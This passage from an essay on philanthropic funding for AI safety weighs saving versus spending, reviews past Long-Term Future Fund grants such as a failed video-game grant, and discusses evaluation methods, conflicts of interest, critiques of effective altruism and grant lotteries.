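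That period might be very short. It begins when AI can do safety research well with little human help, and it ends when further research can no longer change the outcome. Spending $10 billion in six months would require a foundation to spend $55 million a day, about 20 times Coefficient Giving's expected rate for 2026. AI companies might also keep their best models for their own research, or charge far more for them if demand surges.

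MacAskill himself worries that good philanthropy may depend on learning from the real world in sequential steps that more AI labour could not speed up. A commenter on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* gives examples such as growing crops in simulated nuclear winter conditions and building pilot factories. New organisations also need time to earn trust and work out what to do. Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in the same comments, expects saved money to be worth little, because it will be too late if things go badly and there will be plenty of funding if they go well.

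The percentages overstate the disagreement about current spending. MacAskill would still fund the good opportunities available now, which he puts at perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He thinks the best grants are often ones that prepare for effective giving later. Preparing to spend on AI labour might include setting up secure computers, making agreements with AI companies for access to their models, and listing research problems that AI could work on. According to Forethought, the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

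A large funder can also test the central assumption before relying on it. It could give several safety groups $1 million each to spend on AI labour, give similar groups $2 million each, and ask outside researchers to compare the results without knowing each group's budget. If doubling the money nearly doubled the useful research, the funder would have reason to keep more in reserve. If the second million added only a few percent, as Cook and Corlouer assumed for the final months, the money would be better spent now on people and organisations.

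## Checking results and answering for the choices

A funder can learn something within a year by comparing groups with different budgets. Its own record is much harder to learn from when a few grants do most of the good. If 2% of a funder's grants are great successes, fifty grants have a 36% chance of including none (0.98 to the fiftieth power). If the true rate is only 1%, that chance is 61%, as in the earlier lognormal example. A funder who initially thought the two rates equally likely and then saw no great success in fifty grants should assign only a 62% probability to the lower rate.

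Comparing funders is no easier. If ten funders all have the same 2% rate of great successes and make fifty grants each, three or four of them will typically have none, and there is a 56% chance that at least one will have three or more. Donors might well give their money to that funder, although it chooses grants no better than the others.

The average impact of past grants is a poor guide to the impact of the next one. If 49 grants each do 1 unit of good and the fiftieth does 500, the average is 1 until the last result comes in and about 11 afterwards. AI safety has the further problem that nobody can observe how much good a grant does, so reviewers usually ask whether each project did what it set out to do.

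### A review of 23 grants

The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) gives the fund's reasons for awarding $875,150 to 21 grantees. Publishing reasons when grants are made lets outsiders later compare a project with its original purpose. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, made this comparison for that round and the previous one, after the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He ran brief searches on Google and two forums, contacted few people, and left out five grants worth $195,000 because of a possible conflict of interest.

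| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere describes this as a success rate of 30–40%, but the first two rows contain 48% of the grants and 41% of the money. If all six projects with unknown outcomes succeeded, the success rate would be 74% of the grants. Some may have succeeded, since Sempere followed up on a few and found work that was unpublished or hard to find.

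The ratings also depend on what counts as success. Robert Miles's $39,000 grant for his videos was rated "more successful than expected" because his average views per video rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere adds that the grant's real value depends on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or wider social change, which he couldn't measure.

His most useful finding for a grantmaker is that people who had already done similar work did markedly better. But a fund that applied this too strictly would support only people who can afford to start unpaid.

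Reviews like this are rare. By 2022 EA Funds, the parent of the Long-Term Future Fund, had received about $50 million and made hundreds of grants without publishing an assessment of its own. One forum reader suggested setting aside 2% of the money for outside evaluators. A fund that gives away $1 million a year would then have $60,000 to examine three years of grants.

### Whether a high success rate is good news

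Sempere found the success rate intuitively disappointing, though he thought it might show that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. Another reader first thought that so many successes might mean the fund was choosing safe projects and missing the rare ones that matter most. Sempere replied that it would be strange to become more enthusiastic about a funder the more it failed.

Both could be right, because a success rate doesn't measure how large the successes are. For example, one fund might make safe grants, 80% of which succeed and do 1 unit of good each. Two other funds might succeed only 20% of the time, with each success doing 10 units of good in the second fund and 1 unit in the third. The three funds average 0.8, 2 and 0.2 units per grant, so the best and worst funds have the same success rate.

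Sempere judged each grant by its own aims, so his table can't show how the good was distributed across grants. The counts could be the same even if one grant did 99% of it. He agreed that the review needed more categories, and a reader proposed one for grants that went extremely well. The table is better evidence about whether the fund's expectations were realistic. Six projects beat them, five met them and six fell short, which is roughly the split one would hope for from realistic expectations.

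### The $100,000 video game

In July 2022 the same fund gave a small games company $100,000 to develop and market a game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI system that won't resist being switched off. Nearly two years later a critic searched for the game and found no trace of it. He pointed out that the money could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives.

The fund manager who had assessed the proposal agreed that the grant looked bad in retrospect and said he probably wouldn't make it again. But he defended the original decision, saying that most early projects of this kind fail and that he had made the grant when money from FTX and others was so plentiful that good opportunities were hard to find.

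At a funding bar of 0.05 basis points per $1 million, the game needed a one in 2 million chance of preventing a catastrophe. No result could confirm or refute that. But the game could only help if the company finished it, people played it, and some of them did something useful as a result, and those steps could be checked.

The first step failed. Universal Paperclips, a game about an AI system that turns everything into paperclips, is a precedent for the other steps. It drew more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. The manager who had backed the grant knew several people who had discovered AI safety ideas through the game, and guessed that this alone was worth over $100,000. Another manager at the fund knew of nobody who had entered the field because of it.

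If an extra safety researcher is worth $125,000, the median in Scott Alexander's survey, a $100,000 grant has to produce 0.8 researchers on average to break even. If the new game had a 20% chance of completion and would then have attracted 45,000 players, it would have needed to turn roughly one player in 11,250 into a researcher. If Universal Paperclips produced two researchers from its first 450,000 players, its rate was one in 225,000, or 20 times lower.

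The grant therefore looks weak even without hindsight, unless familiarity with the idea is valuable in itself. It might be, since one player said the paperclip game had made a later book on AI risk easier to understand. A funder could have done the same calculation in 2022 and asked for a playable prototype before paying the full amount.

### What a funder can check sooner

Written forecasts are the easiest early check. A common score is the average squared gap between each forecast and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure), and lower is better. A funder who gives every grant a 20% chance, and sees 20% succeed, scores 0.16. One who gives half the grants 35% and the other half 5%, and sees each group succeed at its forecast rate, scores 0.138. Both funders predicted the overall success rate correctly, but the second scores better because they could also tell which grants were more likely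 to succeed.

Milestones work best when they test the step that the funder doubts most. For grant B, the model-testing group, the main doubt might be whether any developer will change or delay a model because of the group's findings. Counting the group's tests would be easier but much less informative. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said that agreeing on good milestones could easily double the work of assessing an application, so it makes more sense for a $5 million grant than for a student's stipend.

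A funded project might have been completed without the grant. A funder can estimate how often this happens by tracking the applicants it narrowly rejected. Suppose 14 of the 20 weakest projects it accepted are completed, as are 8 of the 20 strongest it rejected. The grants then probably caused about 6 completions. If each grant was $80,000, the cost per additional completed project was about $267,000, compared with $114,000 if the funder counts all 14. With such small groups, though, much of the difference in completions could be due to chance.

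Two funders can both pass this test and still together claim too much credit. If a project worth 10 units needs $1 million from each funder, each can truthfully say the project would have failed without its money. Each is right to count all 10 units when deciding whether to give, but if both also claim 10 in their annual reports, the total will be 20. One remedy is the Shapley value, a method of dividing credit that gives each funder 5 units here.

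The philosopher Leif Wenar has criticised effective altruists for ignoring other people's contributions when they claim to have saved lives. Commenters on his *Open Letter to Young EAs* reply that donors should consider the difference their gift makes, and that dividing the credit can mislead. The two sides are partly answering different questions, since a donor deciding on one gift needs to know the full difference it makes, while someone adding up the whole field's impact needs to avoid double counting.

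A funder can also make the mistake of rejecting applicants who later succeed. The venture capital firm Bessemer publishes a list of famous companies it declined to back. An AI safety funder could keep a similar list and look for patterns, such as repeatedly turning down people without degrees. The list will always be incomplete, because some good projects end when nobody funds them.

### Stories that can justify anything

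These checks only partly answer a common criticism of expected-value giving, that a clever person can invent a plausible chain of events to justify any grant. During the argument over the video game, one commenter said the dispute was really about size, because most people would accept that some small reduction in the chance of catastrophe is worth more than the 25 or so lives the money could have saved. A critic replied with two chains. In the first, a player learns about AI safety, joins the field and helps solve the problem. In the second, a movement that claims to do the most good pays for video games, so people lose trust in it and avoid AI safety, and the problem goes unsolved. Both chains end with the fate of humanity, and there isn't much evidence for either.

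The argument about size assumes that the grant's effect is positive, but in the second chain it is not. One reply to the critic is to ask, for both chains, how often each step happens in similar cases. Most games attract few players, and most failed grants cause no scandal. Both expected effects then look smaller, probably small enough that a funder can decide using ordinary evidence, such as the company's record.

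In a 2024 Wired article, Wenar attacked charity evaluators for saying too little about the harm that aid can do, and longtermists for making predictions that never count against them. *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (Schliesser, 2024) discusses Richard Pettigrew's reply to the first criticism. Pettigrew grants that the recommended charities have some bad effects and that uncertainty has led evaluators to drop charities, but neither fact shows that donors should stop giving. Commenters on the open letter add that Wenar asks donors to picture the people their gifts might harm, but not the people who will die if they give nothing.

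The second part is harder to answer. Health charities can measure deaths, so evaluators have been able to cut their estimates for bednets severely. No measurement will force an AI safety funder to cut its estimates in the same way. A funder can still answer for its forecasts about the next year or two. One outcome can't show that a 60% forecast was wrong, but if only 30 out of 100 such forecasts come true, the funder was overconfident. Wenar is right that results can't correct estimates of the last step, from a group's published work to a lower risk of catastrophe. That is a reason to shrink those estimates heavily and to prefer grants with more checkable steps, but not to give up on everything unmeasurable, which would leave the risk itself unaddressed.

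### Politics and institutions

Amia Srinivasan complains that the calculations leave out power. Her essay *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* reviews a 2015 book by William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism. MacAskill had helped an Oxford student decide whether to enter politics by estimating her odds of reaching Parliament at one in 30 and the expected value of trying at £8 million. Srinivasan asks how anyone could calculate the value of becoming an anti-capitalist revolutionary, whose success would produce an unrecognisably different society. She argues that the more political a problem is, the less the numbers help and the more people rely on ordinary judgement.

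She concedes that nothing in principle stops effective altruists from supporting radical change, but she worries that in practice their method favours work that fits existing institutions and can lead people to the conclusions they want. She noted that AI risk was popular among Silicon Valley donors, who would naturally like to believe that their own industry decides humanity's future.

Jeff McMahan complains in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* that philosophers' attacks on the movement are often contemptuous and aimed at people as much as at arguments. Srinivasan's remark about Silicon Valley could be criticized in the same way, since a belief can be true even if it flatters the people who hold it. Concern about AI has also spread far beyond the industry. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a poll in which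 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

Pettigrew had said that critics rarely propose a workable alternative. Schliesser, who raises a version of the same objection, responds with the example of South Korea, which went from poverty to wealth within a generation without much help from foreign charity. He thinks better laws and institutions may often do more good than direct giving, and cites Jeremy Bentham's followers, who campaigned for education, free trade and representative government.

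A donor can't reproduce South Korea's history, but the objection is still a serious one in AI safety, where laws may determine whether companies use the research that donors fund. The former head of the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group that closed in 2025 after several major AI safety funders turned it down, estimates that American AI governance has three researchers for every advocate. He suspects that grantmakers with research backgrounds feel more comfortable funding research, though he has an obvious interest in the matter. Open Philanthropy told him that money for lobbying is scarce partly because American tax law treats such gifts less favourably. Both explanations may be true, and a funder can test for the bias he suspects by asking experienced lobbyists to assess the value of some proposals it rejected.

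### Who gave donors the right to decide

Even a funder who chose every grant correctly could be asked what gives them the authority to choose. In *Just Giving* (2018), the political theorist Rob Reich argues that large-scale philanthropy is an exercise of power by people nobody elected and nobody can remove, and that taxpayers subsidise it through deductions. Emma Saunders-Hastings adds in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that good results don't remove the problem, because a donor who decides what is best for other people can subordinate them even while helping them.

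MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) makes a similar criticism of longtermism, saying it concentrates decisions among a few technocrats. Its example is Carrick Flynn, who ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022 with $11 million from a political committee that Sam Bankman-Fried had set up. Some voters there found him baffling, and one thought he was a Russian bot. The people who choose the grants are also an unusual group. Jennifer Rubenstein observed in *The lessons of effective altruism* that the movement's members were mostly young, white and well educated. In the 2024 survey that Forlini cites, members' average age was 32, 75% were white and 69% were male.

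Funders can reply that AI companies impose risks on everyone without a vote either, and that independent research gives the public and its representatives a better basis for deciding. Reich himself defends foundations that test long-term ideas neither companies nor elected politicians would risk, provided that democratic institutions later decide whether to adopt them. This defense fits research and model testing well but fits election spending badly, because election donors are trying to influence who makes the decision.

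Political backlash is a practical reason to care about how groups are funded. Forlini reports that American officials have attacked effective altruism by name, and that opponents of regulation use such attacks to discredit wider worries about AI. Groups with many small donors, or with money from several unrelated sources, are harder to dismiss this way.

### When AI money pays AI's critics

Much of the new money for AI safety will come from people who own shares in AI companies. Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, singles out Anthropic, whose leaders have close ties to effective altruism. Owning these shares creates a conflict of interest as well as a financial risk. A donor with $10 billion in a company's shares would lose $500 million if a critical safety report lowered the price by 5%. That is a hundred times the cost of grant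 B, which might pay for such a report.

A testing group that hopes for another grant may soften a conclusion or choose a less awkward subject, even if the donor never threatens it or asks it to. The bias can also run the other way, since a donor who owns shares in one company gains when safety groups embarrass its rivals, or when regulators adopt rules those rivals can't afford to follow.

Defenders of this funding can point out that people who worked at these companies understand the risks unusually well, and that many joined because they were worried. Refusing their money could leave some groups with none. A conflict of interest also isn't evidence that a particular finding is wrong. But it reduces the value of even good work, because outsiders can't easily tell whether a favourable report is honest or its writers were afraid to criticise.

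The best protections limit what the donor can do after making the gift. A donor can pay for several years in advance, give through an independent foundation that sells the donated shares, and promise in writing that grantees may publish anything. A testing group can cap the share of its budget that comes from people connected with any one company. None of this helps if the company controls access to the evidence. METR could examine Anthropic's research only because Anthropic gave it access, and readers can't see most of what METR found informative.

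Conflicts of interest inside the field are smaller but more common. Sempere had to exclude five of the 28 grants he might have reviewed, about a fifth of the money, because of conflicts. Most grantmakers know many of their applicants. Recusal is the usual remedy, but in a field with perhaps 30 to 60 full-time grantmakers, it may leave nobody who understands the proposal, so funders sometimes need outside reviewers.

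### Borrowing from traditional foundations

The former head of the Center for AI Policy also argues that AI safety funders should choose grants more like traditional foundations. He looked at the staff of five large funders and found nobody on their AI safety teams who had made grants outside effective altruism. He had earlier helped run competitions for homelessness funding in about 30 American counties. Applicants knew the scoring rules beforehand. A housing project could earn up to 8 points for providing the apartments it had promised and 3 for enrolling residents in health insurance, and independent judges scored anything that couldn't be counted. The organisers then published the scores.

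By contrast, the letters rejecting his own group contained no scores or benchmarks, so he couldn't tell how many meetings with officials or changes to bills the funders expected for $2 million. He suggests spending about half a percent of the grant budget on designing and explaining written criteria. He would let grantmakers overrule the scores if they recorded why.

One grantmaker objected that a group judged on its meetings with Congress would hold more meetings. Scoring the quality of the meetings would reduce that problem. A more serious difficulty is that AI safety funders don't know which features of a proposal predict success, so a detailed score sheet could make their guesses look like knowledge. Homelessness funders, by contrast, know that an apartment helps.

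Adding up points can also favour the wrong grants. Suppose two proposals are scored out of 10 for the importance of the problem, the quality of the team and the chance that developers will use the result. One scores 9, 9 and 1, and the other scores 6, 6 and 6. The first has the higher total, 19 to 18. But excellent work achieves little if nobody uses it. If impact depends on the three scores multiplied together, the second proposal is better, by 216 to 81.

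Funders would still gain by adopting part of the proposal. Published criteria would spare weak applicants the effort of applying and help strong ones plan. A rough estimate in a common unit would make mistakes visible. Some grantmakers have discussed "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, so a reduction of one basis point equals 100 microdooms. After a few dozen grants, a funder could check whether high scores had predicted completed projects and useful results. If they hadn't, it should change the scores or stop using them.

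### Drawing lots

If reviewers can't tell which of many decent proposals are best, a funder can choose among them at random. In a partial lottery, reviewers first remove weak or dangerous proposals and accept any that are clearly outstanding. The rest go into a draw. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used lotteries for some exploratory research grants since 2013, and the British Academy began using one for small grants in 2022.

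How much benefit a lottery loses depends on how well the reviewers can rank the proposals. Suppose 40 proposals are left in the middle and the funder can afford 20. If the reviewers' ranking would be no better than chance, a lottery loses nothing and saves the time needed to rank them. If the top half would do 20% more good than the bottom half, and reviewers could identify it, a lottery loses on average about 8% of the good that funding the top half would do.

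Choosing grantees by lottery gives the funder a fair experiment. Comparing accepted applicants with narrowly rejected ones is misleading if the accepted ones were better to begin with, but a lottery removes that difference on average. Suppose that, over several rounds, 70 of 100 winners and 40 of 100 losers complete their projects. The grants would then have raised the completion rate by about 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 13 points. The experiment could show whether the money changed what people did, but great successes are too rare for it to show which group did more good in total.

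Lotteries suit grants like A, which are small and numerous. They make little sense for grants like C, because a funder sees few proposals of that size and can investigate each one. They are also unsuitable for choosing between proposals that might do serious harm. A funder uncomfortable with lotteries could start by allocating a tenth of its small-grants budget this way and compare the results with those of the grants its staff chose from the same pool.
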